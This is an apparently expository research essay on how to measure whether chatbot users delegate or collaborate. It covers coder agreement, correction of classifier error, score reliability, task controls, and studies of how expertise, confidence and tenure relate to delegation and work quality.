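| The user asks for one small step after another until the chatbot has solved the whole problem | Delegative | The requests add up to the complete solution |
| The user asks for a hint and gets the full answer | Augmentative, with a note | The user didn't ask for the answer, though they may go on to use it |
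| The user pastes in error messages without comment | Delegative | The chatbot does the diagnosis |
| The user sends one request and never replies | Judge the request | Silence doesn't show whether the user accepted, edited or abandoned the answer |

The rules for small steps and unrequested answers follow *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which sorts learners' requests into four levels: no request for help, guided help, an intermediate result and a complete answer. It separately flags small requests that together add up to the whole solution, and cases where the chatbot gives more than the learner asked for. It also records whether learners wrote anything in the answer box before they first asked for help, which a chat history alone can't show.

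The coders also need an option for conversations with no task, because forcing them to label a message such as "Hi" as delegative or augmentative would produce arbitrary labels. Shao and colleagues found no actionable task in 34% of the Claude.ai conversations they studied. Nora excludes conversations with no task, which leaves her with 12,000, and reports how many she excluded.

### Having two people code a sample

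Two coders independently label 200 randomly chosen conversations.

| | Second coder: delegative | Second coder: augmentative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: delegative | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| First coder: augmentative | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of the 200, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of this agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain that Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each label. Both of Nora's coders chose "delegative" 40% of the time and "augmentative" 60% of the time:

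chance agreement = (0.40 × 0.40) + (0.60 × 0.60) = 0.52

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. Nora's coders disagree on 20% of conversations, which is about 42% of the 48% expected by chance. With only 200 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is roughly 0.47 to 0.70.

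Nora also calculates agreement separately for each label, because a high overall figure can hide poor agreement on a rare label. Each coder labeled 80 conversations delegative, and 60 of these were the same conversations, so agreement on that label is 75%. Agreement on the augmentative label is 83% (100 of 120).

A kappa of 0.58 is too low to move on, so Nora reads the 40 disagreements. In 26 of them, the person describes their circumstances and asks for advice, and one coder had treated the description as a contribution to the thinking. Nora adds the first rule in the codebook table, and the coders try again on new conversations, because recoding the same 200 after discussing them would partly test their memory. If agreement stayed low after several attempts, it would be sensible to conclude that transcripts don't contain enough information for this definition, and Nora would need a different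 one.

### Tuning the classifier and testing it

Once the coders have settled their disagreements, Nora can use the 200 labelled conversations to improve the classifier's instructions. Like the ten that Shao and colleagues used for tuning, these conversations can't also serve as a fair test. The coders therefore label another 400 random conversations without seeing the classifier's answers, and again settle their disagreements. These come from users who aren't in the first 200, so the classifier can't score better just because its instructions happen to suit one person's way of writing.

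| | Classifier: delegative | Classifier: augmentative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: delegative | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Coders: augmentative | 48 | 192 | 240 |

The classifier correctly labels 136 of the 160 delegative conversations (a sensitivity of 0.85) and 192 of the 240 augmentative ones (a specificity of 0.80). If Nora changes the instructions to fix some of the 72 errors, she needs a new test sample.

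A second check can show lower agreement than the first. When labelling thinking aloud, Li and colleagues' models agreed with a researcher at a kappa of 0.75 in 60 Connect Four messages, but only 0.62 in the later blind sample of 150. That sample also included Othello, so the difference may come partly from the game.

Nora's coders have now labelled 600 conversations, or 5% of the total. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10%. How Nora chooses the conversations also matters. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction method that works even when a model's labels are badly biased, but only if the researcher knows each conversation's probability of being chosen for human coding. Nora wouldn't know these probabilities if she picked conversations because they looked interesting.

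### Correcting the total

The classifier labels 45% of the 12,000 conversations delegative. This is probably too high, because augmentative conversations are more common and the classifier mislabels a fifth of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which it credits to Rogan and Gladen (1978), by writing the observed share as the sum of correct and false detections:

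observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.45 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.38

So about 38% of the conversations are delegative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that raw labels overstate a low share and understate a high one. With Nora's error rates, raw labels would overstate delegation whenever the true share was below 57%.

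The corrected figure is uncertain because Nora estimated the error rates from only 400 conversations. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about six percentage points either way. Surprisingly, the margin is smaller without the classifier. The coders found 160 delegative conversations in their random sample of 400, which is 40%, with a margin of about five points.

A different correction makes better use of both sets of labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the coders' figure and uses the classifier to adjust for an unusual sample. The classifier labelled 46% of the coders' 400 conversations delegative, compared with 45% of all the conversations, so the sample probably contains slightly too much delegation. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests, a weight chosen to reduce the variance determines the size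 of the adjustment. Here the best weight is about 0.6:

corrected share = 0.40 + 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.46) = 0.39

| Method | Estimated share | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels, uncorrected | 45% | 1–2 points, but this leaves out labelling errors |
| Coders' 400 labels alone | 40% | 5 points |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 38% | 6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 39% | 4 points |

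The correction from sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the coded sample has a different mix of labels from the full dataset, for example because Nora chose equal numbers of each label. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in such cases if the error rates are the same in both sets, whereas other common corrections can be biased. All of these methods treat the coders' settled labels as correct, so they estimate how much delegation Nora's coders would have found if they had read every transcript. A team with another codebook might find a different amount.

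Comparing groups is riskier, because the classifier may make more mistakes with one group than with another. Suppose Nora compares people writing in their first language with people writing in a second language, and the true shares of delegation are 40% and 36%. Second-language writers send shorter messages, which the classifier tends to mistake for delegation. Its specificity is 0.80 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, and its sensitivity is 0.85 for both. It therefore labels 46% of the first group's transcripts and 50% of the second's as delegation, which reverses the true order. If Nora corrects both figures with the first group's error rates, she gets 40% and 46%, so the order is still wrong and the gap has grown from 4 points to 6.

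This can happen with real data. Fiedler compared how accurately two language models answered test questions, using a third model as the judge. On the biology questions, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group before comparing them. A low value means any correction will be unstable, and a clear difference between groups means they shouldn't share error rates. In Nora's example the values are 0.65 and 0.55, so she needs a separate coded sample for each group.

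### From conversations to people

Nora next wants to give each person a delegation score, the share of their conversations that are delegative. A score based on a few conversations is very noisy. Someone who delegates in 38% of their conversations in the long run has about a one in eleven chance of not delegating in any of five conversations.

Reliability is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from chance. To estimate it for a single conversation, Nora can fit a model that separates variation between users from variation within each user's conversations. Suppose she finds that two conversations by the same user correlate at 0.15. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Hilden, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *How many days are needed?*, apply to fitness trackers, gives the reliability of an average over n conversations:

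reliability = (n × 0.15) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.15)

For five conversations, this is 0.75 ÷ 1.60 = 0.47. For 20, it is 3.00 ÷ 3.85 = 0.78. The usual target is 0.80, which would take 23 conversations per person.

Low reliability makes correlations with other measures look weaker than they are. If delegation and another trait had a correlation of 0.30 when measured perfectly, Nora would expect to find only about 0.21 with scores based on five conversations, and 0.26 with 20. She might then wrongly conclude that delegation is barely related to that trait.

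Anthropic faced this problem with the survey it launched in April 2026, which linked people's answers to their use of Claude. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five "to reduce sampling noise". If the correlation between sessions were also 0.15, the figure invented for Nora's example, reliability would range from 0.47 for people with five sessions to 0.78 for those with 20. The cut-off removes the noisiest scores but also light users, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that light users of Copilot behaved quite differently from heavy ones. Nora could instead keep everyone and use a model that gives less weight to scores based on few conversations.

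Many users don't have 20 conversations to sample. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) excluded WildChat users with three or fewer sessions from their analysis in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, and the median remaining user still had only eight. With Nora's correlation, eight conversations would give a reliability of 0.59.

The formula can also give estimates that are too high, because it assumes that conversations by the same person are independent once we account for that person's usual behaviour. Hilden and colleagues tested it on people who wore activity trackers for about a year, and found that it could substantially overestimate how well averages from two separate periods would match. Chat histories probably have the same problem. If someone spends a week preparing one presentation, 20 conversations from that week will look consistent but will be a poor guide to what the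 person does in other weeks. It is therefore better to spread the sample over several months and check whether scores from the first half predict those from the second.

A highly reliable score can still be wrong. If the classifier always mistakes one person's brief style for delegation, that person's score will be consistently too high. The classifier's errors also narrow the range of scores. With Nora's error rates, a person who never delegates would score 20% on average, and one who always delegates would score 85%. It is better to estimate everyone's scores together, in a model that includes the error rates, than to correct each person's score separately. Separate correction would give someone with no conversations labelled delegative an impossible score of −31%.

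### Controlling for the task

Even an accurate and reliable score can mislead, because people bring different tasks to a chatbot. Suppose two of Nora's volunteers, Owen and Lila, each have 20 conversations. Owen has 15 about slide decks and five about his health, while Lila has five about slide decks and 15 about her health. Both behave exactly like the average Claude user in Shao and colleagues' data, where 58.7% of conversations about slide decks and 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance were AI-led. We would expect Owen to delegate about 45% of his conversations and Lila about 18%. Owen would look like a much heavier delegator, but only because he brought different tasks.

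In experiments, delegation also differs greatly between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the odds that participants delegated were about 2.3 times as high for travel questions as for grammar questions, and 3.2 times as high for image questions as for grammar questions, after accounting for their beliefs about the AI's performance.

Nora therefore fits a model in which the chance that a conversation is delegative depends on both the person and the task:

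log-odds of delegation = baseline + person + task + product and model version

The person term measures how much more or less someone delegates than we would expect from their mix of tasks. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly uses separate terms for each participant and each question. Nora includes the model version because habits can change with it. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users settled into a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, but began to vary it again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

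After Nora accounts for the task, the correlation between two conversations by the same person falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Part of what looked like a personal habit was people repeatedly bringing the same kinds of task. The reliability of a score based on 20 conversations falls from 0.78 to 0.63, and she would need 46 conversations per person to reach 0.80. A dataset can therefore be large enough to measure how much people delegate overall but too small to show which people tend to delegate.

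If Nora adjusts for the task using a broad category such as "writing", she will treat a wedding speech and a parking appeal as equivalent. If the categories are very narrow, few people will share a task and she will have little to compare. People who like to delegate may also choose tasks that are easy to hand over, in which case the adjustment removes part of the habit she wants to measure. She should report each person's score with and without the adjustment.

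The same model can help explain why people delegate less when the stakes are higher. Perhaps cautious people bring riskier tasks, or perhaps the same person becomes more careful when a mistake would do more harm. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* separated these two kinds of effect for trust by comparing each participant's trust in a trial with their own average. Nora can do the same for stakes by including one term for each person's average stakes and another for how far each conversation's stakes differ from that average.

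The classifier's errors also affect this model. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews evidence that treating predicted labels as observations can bias both the estimated effects and their margins of error. Random mistakes mostly make relationships look weaker, but mistakes that are more common for some tasks or people can create relationships that don't exist. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that uses the human labels to correct such analyses, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R. For this to work well, Nora would need enough coded conversations of each major task type, and her 400 may be too few. To find out how large a sample the study needs, Fan recommends simulating all of it, including the grouping of conversations by person and the classifier's mistakes, before collecting any data.

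## Do skilled users delegate less?

Experience with the chatbot, expertise in the subject and confidence could all affect how much people delegate, and the evidence differs for each. A student who has talked to Claude every day for two years probably knows how to phrase a request, even on a subject they know little about. A tax accountant who opened an account yesterday may not, but can tell when an answer about tax is wrong. Either of them may also be overconfident or underconfident.

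### Experience with the chatbot

The largest comparison uses tenure, the time since a user signed up. For its March 2026 report, Anthropic took a week of Claude.ai conversations from February and separated users who had signed up at least six months earlier from everyone else. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of that report, reproduces its table of averages:

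| | Under six months | Six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| AI autonomy, 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Conversations for work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |

In the first two rows, the automation share is 49.8% for newer users and 41.5% for experienced ones. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that experienced users might automate more, but now says these results count against that idea.

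The autonomy ratings suggest a much smaller difference. Experienced users are less likely to hand over a task in one go, but they leave almost as many decisions to Claude. This may be because they bring harder tasks. A reader would need 12.3 years of education to understand their prompts, compared with 11.5 for newer users, and people generally give Claude slightly more autonomy when a task is complex. If both groups brought the same tasks, the gap in autonomy might be wider.

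The 8.7-point gap in directive requests might be narrower within a single kind of task, though. The tasks with the longest-standing users included revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup, while newer users more often wanted haikus, sports scores and food for a party. Revising a manuscript takes many more requests than getting a haiku, which usually takes one. Like Owen and Lila with their slide decks and health questions, the two groups could look different mainly because of what they ask for. Anthropic's adjusted comparisons concern success rates, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain.

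For success, the adjustments make less difference than one might expect. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and in a simple regression, experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Within the same narrow task, such as valuing a specific company, the gap was about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. (Anthropic's summary mentions a 10% higher success rate, which is the relative difference between 66.7% and 73.1%.)

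These regressions compare people by tenure, not by collaboration mode, so they don't test whether experienced users succeed because they delegate less. The success rating may also favour people who iterate, because Claude has clear evidence of success when a user asks for two corrections and then writes "that works", but little to judge by when someone takes the first answer and leaves.

Experienced users may not have learned anything, either. Anthropic points out that people who signed up early may always have been more technical, and that its data leave out anyone who tried Claude and gave up. An invented example shows how much the loss of those users could affect the average. Of 200 new users, half make directive requests in 50% of their conversations and half in 25%, for an average of 37.5%. Within six months, 80 of the heavier delegators quit because the results disappoint them, and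 everyone else stays. The average among the remaining 120 is 29%, although nobody has changed their habits.

These figures reproduce almost the whole gap in Anthropic's table, but only because four in five of the heavier delegators leave and none of the others do. Less extreme losses would explain less of the gap. Anthropic found similar results with other definitions of high tenure, so the six-month cut-off isn't responsible, but people select themselves into the experienced group under any cut-off. Separating learning from selection would require following the same users over time. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users settled into a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, which gives some reason to doubt that people keep changing for months, although phrasing and delegation are different habits.

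In Claude Code, experienced users delegate more by at least one measure. People can approve each of Claude's actions or let it proceed automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this becomes more common with experience. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic report.

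Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise Claude: new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the extra interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users supervise more closely overall. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Even experienced users interrupt Claude in only about one turn out of ten.

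### The AI Fluency Index

Tenure is only a proxy for skill with AI. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) looked for signs of skill in the conversations themselves. It builds on Dakan and Feller's framework, which lists 24 behaviours they consider part of safe and effective collaboration with AI. Eleven of these can show up in a chat, such as clarifying the goal, specifying a format, checking facts and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, mostly happen elsewhere. Anthropic ran a separate classifier for each of the eleven on 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, recording only whether the behaviour was present.

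Users showed "iteration and refinement" in 85.7% of conversations, meaning they built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response. These conversations averaged 2.67 other fluency behaviours, compared with 1.33 in conversations without iteration. Anthropic concludes that the most common form of fluency is augmentative, with users treating Claude as a thought partner.

That conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic set up the study. The framework counts iteration as fluency, so someone who explains a task well enough to get a good result the first time scores lower because they didn't need a second attempt. The sample also leaves out such people because it includes only conversations with several rounds. Joan's page of budget instructions shows a clear goal and an exact format, but her conversation would not have qualified. Anthropic read 200 of the chats it had screened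 out and found no fluency behaviours. However, it describes the screening as removing greetings, single words, test messages and small talk, so this check is weak evidence about well-specified single requests.

Length is another problem, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to show any behaviour. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each turn, the chance of seeing it at least once in n turns is:

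chance of appearing = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose each behaviour has an independent 5% chance of appearing in any turn. Its chance of appearing at least once is then 14% over three turns and 40% over ten. With ten behaviours besides iteration, we would expect an average of 1.4 of them in a three-turn conversation, 2.6 in a six-turn one and 4.0 in a ten-turn one. Comparing three-turn conversations with six-turn ones would therefore nearly reproduce Anthropic's result without any difference in skill. Anthropic reports no adjustment for length.

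Some of the differences are too large for length to explain easily. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations with iteration, and four times as likely to identify missing context. Under the same assumption, doubling the number of turns can at most double how often a behaviour appears. But these behaviours overlap with iteration by definition. A user who questions an answer is already building on the previous exchange, so a classifier will nearly always find iteration in the same conversation.

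Anthropic's finding about artifacts, such as documents, code and interactive tools, is harder to dismiss. Claude produced an artifact in 12.3% of the conversations. In these, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. Yet they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Conversation length probably doesn't explain this, because users were also more likely to iterate when making artifacts, which should have given them more chances to question the result.

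Users may have assumed that polished work was correct. Anthropic also suggests that facts matter less in some artifacts, such as interface designs, and that people may check their artifacts outside the chat. A user can test a game by playing it, but can't find a false claim in a report just by using it. Separate results for apps and documents would therefore be useful. If users question reports less than they question explanations in the chat, that would be more worrying than the same result for games.

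The index doesn't yet compare new users with experienced ones, though Anthropic plans to do so. For now, it shows which behaviours occur together in longer chats, but we can't use it to determine whether people delegate less as they become more skilled.

### Knowledge of the subject

In Claude Code, people who know more about a task get Claude to do more with each request. In its study of who makes the decisions there, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise on five levels from novice to expert. The rating applies to the task rather than the person's job, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticing the case it handles wrongly. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

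Much of this gap seems to reflect other differences between the sessions. Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, and found that each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and over 430% before adjustment.

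Skilled users also succeed more often. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a classifier judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Among comparable sessions, novices reached this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of other users' sessions.

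A background in programming mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. Anthropic takes this as evidence that understanding the problem matters more than being able to code. That is probably right, but occupation is a rough measure of programming skill, since many scientists and analysts write code regularly.

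The link between expertise and success may look stronger than it is, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. It rated expertise partly by how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. Someone who asks for tests will therefore look more expert, and if the tests pass, they are also hard evidence of success. Conversely, when a session goes wrong for reasons beyond the user's control, the user may become confused and ask vague questions, and the classifier may then mistake them for a novice.

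Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, avoided this problem by measuring expertise before people started. They recruited 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers from one large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. They all used the same AI coding agent and thought aloud as they worked. The dataset didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute and decide what their results could legitimately show.

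The researchers summarise the difference as "experts decide, novices approve". Their codes for each participant's approach allow a count:

| Stage | Approach | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pasted in the task | 3 | 6 |
| Planning | Asked questions | 1 | 5 |
| Planning | Explored the data and divided up the problem | 4 | 1 |
| Implementation | Delegated it to the AI | 3 | 10 |
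| Implementation | Steered the method themselves | 5 | 1 |
| Implementation | Refused to implement anything | 0 | 1 |
| Review | Looked over the surface | 3 | 6 |
| Review | Asked questions | 1 | 5 |
| Review | Gave critical guidance | 4 | 0 |

The summary describes about half of the experts well. Four of them each explored the data, steered the method and criticised the results, but three others pasted in the task, delegated the implementation and reviewed the output superficially. One of the three, a data scientist, gave the work to several AI agents and ran out of time before reading their output. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", the participant said, and described this as their usual way of working.

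Novices often delegated because they had nothing to contribute. One product manager said they would have given the AI much more input if they had had an opinion based on earlier learning. Distrust didn't prevent delegation. A designer, the participant least comfortable with delegating, still handed over the implementation, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

Novices also tended to underestimate how much they delegated. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement on the five levels of the Human Agency Scale, and two researchers later rated what they actually did. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none had claimed less. Among the eight experts, three overestimated their involvement and five underestimated it. Participants had rated their ordinary work, so some of the mismatch could come from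 the unfamiliar task. Even so, a survey that asks people how much they delegate might underestimate delegation among those who know least about the subject.

With only eight experts, one or two different participants could have changed these results considerably. The measure of expertise combines years of experience, how often people did data science with and without AI, and how confident they felt. A high score could therefore reflect experience with AI or confidence as well as knowledge of data science, and the study can't show which of them made the difference.

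*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found no such clear division between experts and novices. The researchers asked 16 people to find mistakes in database queries written in SQL. Eight had used SQL for less than a year, four for one to six years and four for longer. They could use ChatGPT however they liked on three of the four tasks, and the researchers coded how much of the work each prompt delegated. Participants asked only for help with understanding in 41.2% of prompts, for help with a limited step in 33.1%, and for ChatGPT to take over the diagnosis or repair in 25.7%.

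These proportions varied relatively little with SQL experience, but they differed between undergraduates, graduate students and professionals. Undergraduates asked only for help with understanding in 57.7% of their prompts, about twice the share among graduate students (29.0%). Graduate students delegated the diagnosis or repair most often, in 42.0% of prompts. But the undergraduate and graduate groups each had four beginners and one more experienced person, so SQL experience is a poor explanation for the difference.

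The undergraduates' goals are a better explanation. Some wanted to learn, and one said instructors had advised using chatbots to explain concepts. Five of the seven prompts that told ChatGPT not to give the answer came from undergraduates, including one that asked for "just a small hint". But a professional with several years of SQL experience said that at work they would probably paste in the query and let the AI find the mistake, because they were busy. So a beginner who is trying to learn can delegate less than a busy, experienced professional.

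The percentages come from few people. The graduate students' 42.0% corresponds to 13 of 31 prompts from five participants, so one person with a strong habit could account for much of it. Years of SQL use may also be a poor measure of skill. But if expertise reduced delegation as strongly as Ma and colleagues suggest in their summary, we might expect some sign of it in these data.

### Confidence

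Confidence has a more obvious connection with delegation, since people who trust themselves more than the AI have a reason to do the work themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tested this with 240 US adults. Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks: correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. In every trial they answered or let a simulated AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer. They also rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence in themselves and the chance that the AI would be right next time.

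More confident participants delegated less, but their beliefs about the AI mattered more. The coefficients from a model that included both ratings imply that 20 extra points of confidence went with about 27% lower odds of delegating, while 20 extra points of belief in the AI's accuracy went with about 47% higher odds.

The researchers say their hypothesis about confidence was only partially supported, because the effect was robust only when they held beliefs about the AI constant. This could happen if an easy task raises both ratings. A person who finds the grammar questions simple may expect the AI to do well on them too, and the two beliefs would then have opposite effects on delegation and partly cancel out. Confidence also did not predict what people did in the first trial of each task, before they received any feedback, although that estimate was very imprecise.

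The researchers measured participants' confidence in this experiment but did not assign it at random. Some participants may have enjoyed solving problems themselves, which could have made them both more confident and less willing to delegate. To find out whether confidence itself changes behaviour, researchers would need to raise or lower it, for example by giving some people easier practice questions.

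Confidence is also a poor substitute for knowing when to delegate. In the grammar task, participants judged whether sentences were correct, and the simulated AI was right only 30% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so even someone with no confidence had good reason to stop delegating. But participants adjusted their beliefs about the AI only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Those who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate also started the next, unrelated task about 3 points more optimistic.

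Experience at work may lower people's expectations of AI. In a survey for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), respondents with at least 15 years of work experience estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than respondents in their first year did. People who thought AI could do more of their work also had higher automation shares. We might therefore expect experienced workers to delegate less, but Anthropic doesn't report automation shares by years of work experience. Delegating could also raise people's expectations, because those who hand over whole tasks get to see what Claude can do.

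Trust in AI can also make people more confident in the result without improving it. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who reported more trust beforehand were much more confident in their work afterward (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find it more complete or more valid.

### Do experts hand over execution and keep the rest?

Experts using Claude Code get the AI to do more per prompt, but several experts in Ma and colleagues' study kept more of the work under their own control. Both results make sense if experts hand over execution but keep the planning and checking, as Joan did with her budget.

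Some evidence suggests that experts keep the planning, but it is incomplete. Users of Claude Code make most of the planning decisions on average, but Anthropic doesn't report whether experts make a larger share than novices. The length of experts' chains of actions doesn't settle the question, because it falls between the lengths for sessions where users controlled the execution and sessions where Claude controlled the planning. Expert sessions contain more precise directions, but Claude used the precision of directions to identify experts.

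Ma and colleagues' study gives better evidence about planning, since four of the eight experts explored the data and divided up the problem, compared with one of the 12 novices. However, it doesn't fit the idea that experts hand over execution more than novices do. Three of the eight experts delegated the implementation, compared with ten of the 12 novices. Only two experts produced a complete analysis with example results, compared with six novices. This counts against interpreting "steering the method" as another form of planning, with the AI still writing the code, because we would then expect the experts to have got at least as far as the novices.

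Familiarity with the problem may explain why the two studies differ, although neither tested this. One expert who worked closely with the AI during the study said that in their daily job "we just look at the summaries and markdowns", but that they preferred to start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. Experts may need to understand a new problem before they can specify it well enough to hand over the execution, and a 30-minute session could end before they reach that point. Claude Code users probably spend more of their time on projects they already know.

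The claim that experts keep checking the work is the weakest. Half of the experts gave critical guidance when reviewing, and none of the other participants did. Careful review also didn't guarantee that participants would find the most serious error. Many had the AI invent a label for who had left the company, then built a model to predict that label from the same information the AI had used to create it, which made the model look accurate. This error appeared in 11 of the 15 analyses that included a model, and none of those 11 participants noticed it. They included four of the six experts who had built a model. Two other experts, both data scientists, recognised or avoided the problem.

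Participants who stayed more involved understood their own work better (a correlation of 0.73), but those who delegated more produced more complete analyses. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three experts who left most of the work to the AI scored zero. Expertise seems to have helped mainly when people used it during the session. This is separate from whether delegation also weakens what people can do later.

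The collaboration modes don't record who did the planning, so the lower directive share among experienced Claude.ai users doesn't show that they do more of the planning themselves. Anthropic could test that part of the explanation with its existing Claude Code data, by comparing the user's share of planning decisions at each level of expertise. If experts' share were no higher than novices' on similar tasks, the idea that experts delegate only the execution would be hard to defend.

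## Does delegating produce better work while the chatbot is available?

Most experiments on AI at work compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. To find out whether delegating produces better work, researchers have to compare different ways of using the chatbot on the same task, and few have done so.

### Advertising copy and posters

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, had experts and non-experts write advertising copy with and without a language model. The model served either as a "ghostwriter", which did most of the writing, or as a "sounding board", which commented on copy the person had written. They then measured how many clicks the ads got on major social media platforms.

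Non-experts produced better ads when they used the chatbot as a sounding board. Using it as a ghostwriter brought no significant benefit and made experts' ads worse. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* attributes this to anchoring, meaning that people stayed too close to the draft they started from. Non-experts who received feedback wrote copy closer in meaning to the experts' copy. Clicks reflect a real audience's reactions, but an ad can attract clicks without selling anything.

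People may still prefer to have AI write for them. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), participants were willing to give up some of their payment for AI help, especially when the AI could write the text itself and the task was highly creative. AI help made them more productive and confident. But when it wrote the text directly, they felt less accountable for the result, and their writing became less varied.

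In graphic design, the effect depends on which stage of the work the AI helps with. Hou and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, asked 192 students to design a poster promoting a rural county in China. The 84 design students counted as experts and the rest as novices. Everyone sketched ideas, then produced a finished poster. The researchers randomly assigned students to have an AI image generator for the first stage, the second, both or neither.

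Three professional designers rated the work from 1 to 7. AI raised the novelty of the sketches by 1.3 points among students who had it only for the first stage and by 0.8 points among those who had it for both. The effect did not differ significantly between experts and novices. In the second stage, novices still did more creative work with AI. Experts with AI took 57% longer than experts without it, and their posters were no more creative. Screen recordings showed that the experts with AI revised and redid more of their work. In a second experiment, with professional designers and a newer tool, AI also made the designers' ideas more creative but slowed them down when they carried them out.

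Hou and colleagues controlled when people had AI but not how much they delegated to it. Their results are still evidence against a general rule that experts should come up with the ideas and leave the execution to AI. A designer who already knows how a poster should look has to describe it in words, then fix whatever the image generator gets wrong. The results also differ from those for advertising copy, where starting from the model's draft seems to have narrowed people's thinking. A plausible reason for the difference is that the designers could generate many images and choose among them.

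### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe and planned its launch. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the 18 tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

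The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions and data.

| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction to prompting |
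|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
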